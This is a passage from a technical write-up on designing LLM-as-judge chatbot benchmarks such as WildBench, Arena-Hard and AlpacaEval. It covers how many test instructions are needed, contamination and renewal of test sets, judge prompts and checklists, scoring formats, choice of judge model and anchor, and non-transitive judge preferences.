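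Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many instructions such a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the instructions where their results against the anchor differ, detecting this with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes 617 such instructions. Instructions on which both models beat the anchor or both lose to it don't help determine which model is better. Even with the most informative of 22 anchors, only 61% of the instructions were useful, so the benchmark would need about 1,012, compared with the 750 in Arena-Hard v2.0. With the least informative anchor, it would need 1,372.

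If the better model wins 60% of the useful instructions, 251 to 341 are enough. A set of 500 or 750 can therefore separate models that clearly differ, but not the closely matched ones at the top of a leaderboard. This also limits how many categories a maker can divide a test set into. A category with 60 instructions can reveal a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek-V2-Coder and Command R+ in coding, but hardly any smaller ones.

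### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items. On a multiple-choice test, the model may reproduce memorized answers. WildBench and Arena-Hard have no answer key, but a developer who has the prompts can train a model on responses the judge is likely to prefer. This raises the model's score even if the model hasn't improved on other requests.

WildBench's main defence against contamination was to use conversations that WildChat's makers had held back, so that developers who train on the public WildChat data don't accidentally train on the test. They could still train on the roughly 2,300 WildBench examples that are public on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page also offers the 500 prompts from Arena-Hard's first version as a download, and LMArena has a public viewer that shows the judge's verdicts as well.

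Keeping the prompts off the internet wouldn't hide them completely either, because the benchmark's makers have to send them to a company to test its commercial model. Arena's prompts reach developers even earlier, when visitors type them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts through their models on the site.

A developer can also gain from training on similar prompts without seeing the test. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the model developer Cohere, fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

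| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. They show convincingly that Arena data raises Arena-Hard scores a great deal, but MMLU is a poor test of whether the improvement carries over, since a model can become a much better chatbot without learning any more facts. Running the three copies on WildBench would have been more informative, because its prompts are also open-ended but come from a different site.

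### Renewal, promised and actual

The other defence is to replace the test set regularly with prompts that no model can have seen. When Arena announced Arena-Hard in April 2024, it listed freshness among the main goals of a benchmark and told readers to "expect frequent new benchmarks". Lin and colleagues likewise said they would update WildBench regularly, and had already produced two versions.

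Neither project has kept this up. In May 2026, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page listed the last change to the data as 1 May 2025, around the time v2.0 came out. WildBench's leaderboard was still labelled V2 in March 2026, and its makers had not updated the published model responses since August 2024. They edited the dataset's page on 4 March 2026, but no third version followed. In June 2026, the newest WildBench test data from WildEval, a Hugging Face group that includes several of the makers, still dated from May 2024. In August, Stanford AIMS Lab listed the same 1,024 items, with results for 71 models.

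EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, still ran the first Arena-Hard set by default in June 2026, with its original judge and anchor. A high score with these settings is weak evidence of a current model's ability, because the prompts could be in the training data of any model trained after spring 2024 and the anchor is much weaker than current models.

Anyone can try to renew the test set, since BenchBuilder's code is public. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in July 2025 are a natural source, as most of them took place after v2.0 came out. But they have been public for well over a year, so newer models may have trained on them. For an organisation with its own chatbot, recent private logs are a better option if its users have agreed to this use, though outsiders then can't inspect the test.

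Some new conversations repeat earlier requests. In a sample of 197,217 Arena prompts from November 2024 to April 2025, Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates within each month eliminated 20% of prompts on average, and that 7.3% of December 2024's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Arena studied 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. The results are broadly compatible, though the two teams defined duplicates differently. Many of the repeats Arena found were greetings, popular trick questions or one person trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. A difficulty filter would remove most of the greetings, but a benchmark maker should still compare every new prompt with the older public collections before using it.

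Besides taking work, renewing the test set makes new scores incomparable with old ones, so the makers have to run some of the same models on both sets. If one model's score drops much further than the others' on the new prompts, its developer may have trained on the old ones, although a change in the mix of tasks could cause the same drop.

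## Setting up the judge and its scoring scale

After choosing the instructions and collecting the responses, a benchmark's makers must write the judge's prompt, decide what form its verdicts take and choose a model as the judge. WildBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ on nearly all of these choices, and later studies have questioned several of them.

### What the judge reads

The simplest prompt sets no criteria, so the judge has to work out what a good response needs and can miss things. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this with reports on security problems in invented cloud systems. When the prompt gave no criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all of the reports that left out one of the two main problems, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 75%.

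A reference answer helps if the instruction has a correct answer. In a small test on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues cut GPT-4's failure rate as a judge from 70% to 15% by adding a reference answer to the prompt. GPT-4 could often solve such a problem when asked separately, but it accepted mistakes in the responses it was grading. The tenant's email to the landlord has no correct answer. Someone would also have to write hundreds of references for a large set of real instructions.

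Arena-Hard gets around this by having the judge write its own solution before giving a verdict. For the tenant's request, the judge would draft its own email before comparing the two candidates. This makes every verdict more expensive, and there is little evidence that it helps. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared 4,480 judge setups with votes from Chatbot Arena and found that judges did worse when the prompt asked for their own answer or an explanation. Lushtaku and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's prompt and with a shorter one that asks only for two scores. Arena-Hard's prompt cost $1.14 per 1,000 verdicts and the shorter one $0.47, but agreement with human voters was about the same (kappa of 0.16 and 0.17).

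This may not hold for hard technical problems, where a judge might need to find the solution before it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Salinas and colleagues also tested only 2024 models without built-in reasoning, and they warn that reasoning models could change the result. A reasoning model works through the problem first whether or not the prompt tells it to. People can also read a judge's explanations to find out why a verdict went wrong, which is partly why WildBench's prompt asks for the strengths and weaknesses of each response.

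### Making a checklist

To make WildBench's checklists, Lin and colleagues had both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus write questions, so that no list would reflect only one model's idea of a good response. They combined the results and checked by hand that the questions were clear and relevant. For the G20 essay mentioned earlier, the questions include, in shortened form:

- Is the essay longer than 1,200 words?
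- Is the language beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary?
- Does it have plenty of data on how the summit affects the economy, trade and development?
- Does it discuss the role of young people in shaping the future?
- Does it refer to ancient Indian history?
- Is the structure clear and logical?

The first five questions come from the user's request, and the models added the last one. A program could count the words more reliably than a language model can, but the beauty of the language is a matter of taste. In WildBench, the judge reads the checklist and then gives an overall grade or preference instead of adding up the yes answers, so a good essay of 1,150 words can still beat a dull one of 1,300.

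Lin and colleagues tested whether the checklists help by removing them from the pointwise scoring prompt. The Pearson correlation between WildBench's scores and Arena's, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was 0.905 without checklists and 0.925 with them. The paper's main table gives 0.940 for what should be the same score with checklists, so these figures don't all come from one setting. This unexplained difference is almost as large as the improvement from adding checklists.

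The main table also covers only 14 models, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.925 runs from about 0.78 to 0.98. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests if both versions used the same models and responses, but it is still weak evidence that a thousand lists are worth writing and checking.

### Later evidence on checklists

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tried six ways of generating checklists with eight judge models. On 885 pairs of responses with human labels, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. The researchers also tried selective use, running each comparison ten times without a checklist and adding one only if the ten verdicts disagreed enough. This significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method.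 When the judges graded single responses from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No method of generating checklists was best throughout.

*Judge Anything* (2025), which covers tasks involving images, audio or video, reports the opposite, that checklists improve single grades more than comparisons. The tasks differ too much to say which result applies to ordinary chatbot requests. A benchmark maker should therefore test the judge with and without checklists on responses that people have already compared.

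Software can now generate the checklists for such a test. *AutoChecklist* (2026) tested its package on 100 pairs of responses and found that checklist scores were significantly higher for the responses people had preferred. But a judge without a checklist can often pick the preferred response too, so this result shows only that the generated checklists are reasonable.

If a response has to pass every item, a bad checklist can reject most correct responses. For their cloud reports, Asgari and colleagues compared six checks written by hand with twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5. Both lists caught every flawed report, but the handwritten one passed 96% of the correct reports and the generated one only 4%. Most of the checks that wrongly failed a report required something that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. Switching between the three Claude models as judge changed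 these pass rates by only a few percentage points.

Small errors also add up. If ten checks each independently reject 5% of good responses, only about 60% of good responses (0.95^10) pass all ten. Allowing one failed check raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4% on another of the generated lists.

WildBench is less prone to this problem because its judge weighs the items together. Asgari and colleagues found a similar benefit on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people had checked for claims missing from the source text. Sonnet 5.5 passed 41% of the faithful responses when it answered ten checks separately, but 75% when it read the same ten as a paragraph. In a pairwise comparison, an unnecessary item does no harm if both responses fail it. If only one response includes the extra material, the item could change the verdict, probably in favor of the longer response.

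Having a model revise the checklist does not replace human review. When Opus 5.5 reviewed the handwritten checks, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Judges can also apply a sound item too strictly. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with human experts. When the experts marked an item as failed, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were less likely than the experts to mark an item as met, possibly because they treated partial success as failure.

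### Letting an agent try the product

A judge can assess an email by reading it, because the text is all the user will get. But a game's code may look fine even though the player's character falls through the floor. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try out websites and games and gave the judge a recording of what happened.

The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, used 6,858 comparisons made in July 2026 on its coding site, where users try out two websites before they vote. They dropped ties and kept only comparisons where both sites built successfully and the user spent one to ten minutes on them. The agent, GPT 5.6 Luna, took up to 30 steps on each site, such as clicking a button or holding down a key. In the most thorough version, it looked at the screen after each step before choosing the next. In a cheaper version, it planned all the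 steps at the start. In the cheapest version, a program clicked and typed at random, without a model.

The judge received the user's request, the code, a screenshot of the landing page and the recording. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, agreement with the users' votes was 65.6% from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the thorough recording. Guessing would give 50%. More than half of the improvement came from the screenshot, which costs far less than the recording. With GPT 5.6 Luna as judge, neither the screenshot nor the recording made a significant difference.

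Chi and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 20,160 earlier votes. According to the paper's introduction, recordings raised its agreement from 68.2% to 70.2% (the results section gives 70.8% instead of 70.2%). Averaged over the trained models and prompted judges, recordings improved on screenshots by 2.8 points for simulations and 1.7 points for games, more than for any other kind of site. In a separate test on games, the improvement came from the images. Adding the agent's written notes without the images barely changed agreement (68.7%, compared with 68.6% for code alone), while video without the notes raised it to 70.2%.

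Agents also helped with a more objective task. From users' complaints about games, the researchers derived 412 requirements, such as being able to stand on a platform, and labelled each one as working or broken in a particular version of the game. GPT 5.6 Sol's accuracy, averaged across broken and working requirements, was 77.0% from the code alone and 81.6% when it could also play the game. Playing raised its accuracy on broken requirements from 63.0% to 71.1%, but on working ones only from 91.0% to 92.1%.

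The main obstacle is cost. At 30 steps per site, comparing two sites can take 60 agent calls before the judge gives a verdict. Price largely restricted the researchers to a cheap agent. A benchmark with many coding requests could start by adding screenshots and use recordings only for games and simulations. Arena-Hard has many coding requests, but its judge only reads the responses.

### Grades, preferences and probabilities

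The judge's verdict has to become a number before anyone can compute a model's score. The main benchmarks do this in different ways:

| Benchmark | What the judge returns | Value of one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench, pointwise | a grade *S* from 1 to 10 | (*S* − 5) × 2 |
| WildBench, pairwise | one of five preferences | +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 |
| Arena-Hard | one of five preferences, from "A much better" to "B much better" | a result for or against the anchor, with large losses costing more |
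| AlpacaEval | one token naming the better response | the probability of that token |
| JudgeArena | two scores from 0 to 10 | a probability from a logistic function |

WildBench's judge grades responses on a scale where 5 or 6 means fair but with problems such as factual errors, and 9 or 10 means perfect. Lin and colleagues treat 5 as barely acceptable, so they subtract 5 from the grade and double the result, which turns an 8 into 6 and a 1 into −8. This rescaling can't change the order of the models or make a small gap more certain, although they say it differentiates models better. The leaderboard evidently multiplies the average by another 10, so GPT-4 Turbo's listed score of 64.7 corresponds to an average grade of about 8.2.

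Pointwise scoring is cheap because each response needs only one verdict and no anchor. Lin and colleagues report that scoring a model on WildBench costs $5 and takes ten minutes, while pairwise comparison against their three anchors costs three to four times as much. But judges differ in how freely they give high grades. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models grade the same correct reports from 1 to 5. Haiku 5.5 gave the top grade to 12.5% of them, Sonnet 5.5 to 56.2% and Opus 5.5 to 79.2%. Pointwise scores from different judges are therefore not comparable. A judge's generosity matters less in a pairwise comparison because it applies to both responses.

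WildBench's five pairwise verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse", earn the tested model between +1 and −1 in steps of 0.5. Suppose the judge rates Model T's responses to ten instructions as much better twice, slightly better three times, tied once, slightly worse three times and much worse once. T's average is

$$\frac{2(1) + 3(0.5) + 1(0) + 3(-0.5) + 1(-1)}{10} = 0.10$$

If ties count as half a win, the win rate is 55%. Another model with five slight wins, a tie and four heavy losses would have the same win rate but an average reward of −0.15. The five levels therefore show how often a model fails badly, provided the judge can reliably distinguish slight differences from large ones. Arena-Hard's judge uses the same five levels but compares each pair in both orders, giving two verdicts per instruction.

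AlpacaEval's judge produces much less text, only a single token that identifies the better response. The software then reads the probability the judge assigned to that token. If the judge puts 80% on T's response, T earns 0.8 of a win rather than a whole one. This distinguishes a confident verdict from a nearly even one with almost no extra computation, but it works only if the judge's provider reveals token probabilities.

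JudgeArena, the software from Lushtaku and colleagues, gets a probability from ordinary text. The judge reads both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A logistic function turns the difference between the two scores into a preference for A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If T's email scores 8 and the anchor's scores 6, the exponent is −0.6 and T's win probability is 1 / 1.549, or 65%. Equal scores give 50%, and even a score of 10 against 0 gives only 95%. The constant 0.3 sets how much a score gap changes the probability, so with a larger constant, the same scores of 8 and 6 would give T more than 65%.

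To test whether these probabilities are useful, Lushtaku and colleagues replaced the human votes in 2,000 comparisons between 20 Arena models with a judge's verdicts and computed Arena scores from those verdicts. Keeping the probabilities gave smaller errors than reducing each one to a win or a loss, but the average error was still 54 points per model. That is more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

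Pointwise and pairwise scoring can also contradict each other. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that grades one email higher but prefers the other when it sees them together. The researchers trained a judge with 8 billion parameters, partly through a consistency stage that rewarded it when the two methods agreed. On one test set, the judge matched human labels in 69.6% of cases before any of the training, 74.5% after training without the consistency stage, and 76.8% after the full training. Validating a judge with one method therefore doesn't show that it works equally well with the other.

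### A search through 4,480 judge setups

Benchmark makers usually change the judge model, the prompt and the scoring format together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Salinas and colleagues varied them systematically. They combined seven open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with 80 prompts and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). They ran each combination with the responses in one order or in both.

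The researchers compared judge setups by checking single verdicts against human votes. This takes far less data to distinguish judges than comparing each setup's model ranking with Arena's, as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do, which would have cost over $2 million. With 6,500 verdicts, a 72-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 50% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter one 48%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The correlations between their model rankings and Arena's were 0.88 and 0.90, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.05, too uncertain to show which judge was better.

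The researchers also eliminated weak setups early. They ran all 4,480 setups on 400 instructions, then the best 1,200 setups on 1,200 instructions, and finally the best 400 setups on 3,548 instructions. This took about 4.65 million verdicts and cost roughly $2,100 in computing time.

The choice of judge model mattered most, and the output format mattered almost as much. Two separate scores from 0 to 10 worked better than a letter, a five-level verdict, a single number from 0 to 1 or an average over five criteria. Judging each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results helped, while higher temperatures hurt. An example in the prompt helped the larger models but hurt the smaller ones. Requiring the output in JSON, a format that software can read easily, made little difference.

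On 3,000 new instructions, the best large judge agreed with voters 49% of the time and cost $0.48 per 1,000 verdicts. GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's prompt agreed 50% of the time and cost $1.20. These percentages look low partly because voters could also choose a tie, so random verdicts would match only 33% of votes. Always choosing the longer response matched 42%, only 7 to 8 percentage points less than the two judges.

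JudgeArena's standard settings come from this study. The software applies them to AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so its scores are not comparable with those on the benchmarks' own leaderboards.

### Choosing the judge model

Lushtaku and colleagues compared newer judges on 100 English instructions from the Arena 140K set. They used the two-score prompt for every judge except the last one in the table. Kappa here measures agreement with the human votes.

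| Judge | Weights | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | closed | 0.17 | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | open | 0.15 | $4.16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | open | 0.14 | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.13 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | open | 0.12 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | closed | 0.11 | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B, trained as a judge | open | 0.08 | $0.74 |

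The margin of error is about 0.03 either way, so the order of the top few is uncertain. Even so, the cheapest judge was at least as good as one costing 16 times as much. Arena-Hard v2.0 judges responses to 750 instructions in both orders, so it needs 1,500 verdicts per model. At these rates, judging one model would cost about 38 cents with Gemma 4 31B and $6.24 with Qwen3.5 122B, though long responses would raise both figures. The table includes only one small OpenAI model and no Claude models, so it doesn't show how much better the strongest closed judges might be.

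Very small models are cheaper to run but not worth using as judges. In tests by Salinas and colleagues, models below 7 billion parameters did no better with a standard prompt than always picking the longer response. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also points out that the early studies of strong judges such as GPT-4 don't show that smaller local models are equally reliable.

A model trained specifically to judge can do well on data like its training data but badly on other data. PandaLM-7B, an early example, was right 62% of the time on its own test set but only 38% of the time on votes from Chatbot Arena. Arena has enough data to avoid this problem on its own site, and has trained a pointwise judge on millions of its votes. Arena's *AutoEval scores* reports that this judge predicts preferences 8–10% more accurately than prompted models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.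 But a benchmark that used this judge could hardly cite agreement with Arena as independent support.

Several judges aren't necessarily better than one. Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges on WildBench, found that all three ranked the models very similarly, and recommended using a single judge to save money.

### Retired judges and repeatable runs

A closed model can become unavailable as a judge when its provider shuts it down. OpenAI labels its models active, deprecated or shut down, and those that are shut down no longer accept requests through the standard programming interface (API). The GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first Arena-Hard used as a judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, went offline on 26 March 2026, according to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Nobody can now add a model to those leaderboards under the original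 conditions. The makers would have to choose a new judge and use it to rescore the stored responses of every older model.

Even the retirement date can be unclear. The same post criticizes OpenAI for listing "gpt-4-turbo" among its upcoming shutdowns but not the dated version that name points to. m-Arena-Hard, a translated version of Arena-Hard, originally used GPT-4o as its judge, and its two releases used different versions of the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* seemed to say that developers would lose GPT-4o, but when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT that month, the API did not immediately change. Benchmark makers have to check the retirement date for the exact version they use, on the service where they use it.

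If the judge has open weights, the benchmark's makers can keep a copy indefinitely, and the judge's developer can't change it without their knowledge. Running the judge on someone else's server loses part of this advantage, because the host controls the software and settings. Lushtaku and colleagues ran most of their open judges through a hosting service.

To let others repeat a run, JudgeArena saves a file with most of the necessary details. Anyone building their own system should record at least:

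- the dated version of the judge and every tested model, and where each one ran
- the full judge prompt, the temperature and whether the judge saw both orders
- which instructions the run included
- the software versions and the exact command
- every response and verdict, including any the software couldn't read
- the length limits, and how often a prompt or response reached them

Limits on response length are easy to overlook. In a comparison of eight small models by Lushtaku and colleagues, 24% of EuroLLM-1.7B's responses were cut off at the limit. Some of these were probably failures anyway, such as endless repetition, but a reader who sees only the low score can't tell how much the cut-off contributed. Even complete records don't guarantee identical results, because GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs and hosted closed models can change without notice. Saving the judge's original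 verdicts at least lets others recompute the scores once the judge is no longer available.

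## Choosing opponents and turning verdicts into a ranking

The most thorough pairwise ranking compares every model with every other, but the number of verdicts grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so on the 750 instructions of Arena-Hard v2.0 a judge must give 173,250 verdicts, or twice as many if it sees both orders. Comparing each model only with a single anchor takes about 16,500. Adding a 23rd model takes another 16,500 verdicts without an anchor but only 750 with one.

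Comparing each model only with a single anchor requires fewer judgments, but the judge never compares two tested models directly. If Model T beats the anchor more often than Model U does, the benchmark's makers infer that T is better than U. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't add any evidence, because with one anchor it puts the models in the same order as their win rates. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which anchor the makers choose.

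### Why the strongest model was the worst anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of anchor affects the ranking. They had five open judges compare all pairs of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 verdicts, and computed a full ranking from each judge's verdicts. They then used each of the 22 models as the only anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one.

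They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table converts tau into the number of pairs, out of 231, that each anchor put in the wrong order.

| Judge | Best anchor | Wrong pairs, best anchor | Wrong pairs, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | four models tied | 6 | 39 |
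| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-4.5 | 5 | 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.5 | 4 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | o1 and o3-mini | 4 | 21 |

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst anchor for all five judges. (A summary table in the same paper lists 27 wrong pairs instead of 39 for the worst anchor with GPT-OSS 120B, with no explanation of the difference.) Plotting tau against each anchor's own rank gave an inverted U, with the best anchors in the middle of the ranking and the worst at the top and bottom. The researchers found a similar pattern on AlpacaEval, where they used 11 models, or 55 pairs. Two mid-range anchors produced one wrong pair each, the weak Falcon 40B produced 11, and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one AlpacaEval itself uses, produced six.

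A very strong anchor is poor for ranking other models because they usually lose to it. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 instructions, and those results do little to show which of the other models is better. A very weak anchor is also uninformative, because the other models usually beat it.

Arena-Hard v2.0's anchor for technical prompts, o3-mini, did well in this study. But whether an anchor falls in the middle depends on the models being ranked, and the 22 models here date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in late 2026 would probably beat o3-mini on most instructions, which would put it at the bottom end of the curve. Maintainers of a long-running leaderboard therefore have to replace the anchor from time to time and rerun older models against the new one.

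### Informative instructions

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call an instruction informative for two models if the judge's verdicts on them, each compared with the anchor, are different. Suppose three models face the same anchor on four instructions:

| Instruction | Model T | Model U | Model W | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses | loses | loses | none |
| 2 | wins | loses | loses | T–U and T–W |
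| 3 | wins | ties | loses | all three |
| 4 | wins | wins | wins | none |

Three models form three pairs, so four instructions offer 12 chances to tell two models apart. The anchor's informativeness is the share of these that succeed:

$$I = \frac{0 + 2 + 3 + 0}{4 \times 3} = 0.42$$

If the judge could only declare a win or a loss, at most two of the three pairs could differ on any instruction. With many models, the maximum falls to about half of the pairs, when half of the models beat the anchor. Ties and degrees of preference raise the limit, because "slightly worse" and "much worse" count as different verdicts. This is how o3 reached 45% with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even though it beat every other model on two thirds of the instructions. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, reached 51%, and o3-mini had the highest share, 61%.

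Informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the anchors reproduced the full ranking from DeepSeek-V3 as judge. It is a useful warning sign but doesn't reliably identify the best anchor, since Gemma 3 27B, the best for that judge, was only 13th in informativeness. A judge that answered at random would also give varied verdicts, so high informativeness is meaningful only if the judge is reasonably accurate.

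### How many instructions a comparison needs

The figure of 617 informative instructions, mentioned earlier for a model that does better on 55% of them, comes from a sign test. This test counts the instructions where two models' verdicts differ and asks whether one model's share is too far above 50% to be luck. For a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, the standard formula is

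$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 616.2$$

which rounds up to 617. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The advantage is in the denominator and the whole fraction is squared, so detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many instructions.

Dividing 617 by the anchor's informativeness gives 1,012 instructions for o3-mini and 1,372 for o3. By the same formula, a test with the 750 instructions in Arena-Hard v2.0 would have about a 69% chance of detecting this advantage with o3-mini as the anchor and a 58% chance with o3.

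These figures assume a one-sided test, which is appropriate for checking whether a new model beats an old one. On a leaderboard, either model could be ahead, so the test should be two-sided. That requires 783 informative instructions, or 1,284 to 1,740 in total.

The sign test also ignores the size of each difference, so a slight loss against a tie counts the same as a heavy loss against a clear win. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight. In a simulation based on the study's own verdicts, with 54% of instructions informative, it needed 930 instructions, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Switching tests requires no extra data, but the requirement is still more than 750 instructions.

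### When to avoid an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside anchor unless necessary. If researchers want to know whether a new training method improves on an old one, they should compare the two resulting models directly. With three models, comparing all three pairs takes three verdicts per instruction, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor.

Many projects don't need a full ranking, even with four or more models. A team that has developed a new method, a cheaper version and an enhanced version could compare the new method with a standard baseline, the enhanced version with the new method, and the cheaper version with either. It would then report those win rates and draw no conclusions about other pairs.

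An anchor makes sense for a leaderboard, where every model needs a position. The researchers recommend choosing one from the middle of a similar leaderboard, testing it on a small sample, and publishing its informativeness with the results. With only ten instructions and at least three models, the estimated informativeness of the 22 anchors correlated at above 0.86 with the figures from the full benchmark, and the strongest and weakest models consistently ranked near the bottom for informativeness. Comparing eight models with each other on ten instructions takes only 280 verdicts.

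### When preferences go in circles

Ranking models through an anchor also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge comparing three emails to the tenant's landlord could violate this assumption, and then no ranking would fit all three verdicts. It might prefer A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B is more polite, and C to A because C cites the lease.

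Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive preferences among 20 models on AlpacaEval. They had the judge compare each pair twice in each order and averaged its probabilities, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength and 8.5% for three similar models. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how much the models differed in strength.

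Most of these cases involved ties, for example when A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. Without the tie category, GPT-4 Turbo's rates were only 0.25% to 2.86%. Response order was also a major factor. For the three similar models, the judge's preferences were inconsistent on 68 instructions, and on 67 of them at least one preference changed when the responses swapped places. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but more than doubled the number of inconsistent cases, to 153.

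The inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over the 805 instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged both orders, they found no cycles among the 20 models' overall win rates. A cycle appeared when they kept just one verdict per comparison, with the order chosen at random. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Smaller departures from transitivity remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, only four kept the same rank throughout. That count overstates the problem, because 805 instructions are too few to separate closely matched models reliably, and some of them would have changed places even with a perfectly consistent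 judge.

Later studies found different rates of strict cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that weaker judges are less consistent, but a judge's release date is a poor guide, since Gemini 2.5 is newer than GPT-4o. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare summaries from eight systems for coherence, and cycles made up 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three. Because each document had 56 such groups, even these low rates left a third to a half of the documents with at least one cycle. Changing verdicts to remove the cycles did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

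In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found practically no strict cycles when six judges compared school reading passages and student essays. But in 4% to 29% of groups of three, two pairs tied and the third had a winner. They argue that this can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

They also argue that errors between close competitors do little damage to a ranking. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69), because Gemma was much more consistent on passages that were far apart. This is reassuring for a benchmark that covers a wide range of models, but less so at the top of a leaderboard, where nearly all the models are close.

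### Several anchors or many opponents

WildBench uses three anchors of different strength because Lin and colleagues considered a single anchor too noisy and biased. The order of two models can change with the anchor. Scores are average rewards on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Anchor | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −19.0 | −20.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2 | 46.3 |
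| Average of all three | 21.0 | 20.1 |

Claude 3 Opus leads only when Claude 3 Haiku is the anchor. The gaps are small enough that the two models may be tied. Averaging over three anchors makes the result less dependent on one opponent, but it triples the number of verdicts, and a well-chosen single anchor may do as well. Claude 3 Haiku, the middle anchor, matched Arena's scores as closely on its own as all three did together.

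Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested several anchors, adding them one at a time in random order. Rankings based on a single random anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the full ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3. Adding more anchors increased the agreement, but by less than the gap between o3 and a random anchor, so it makes sense to find one good anchor before adding a second.

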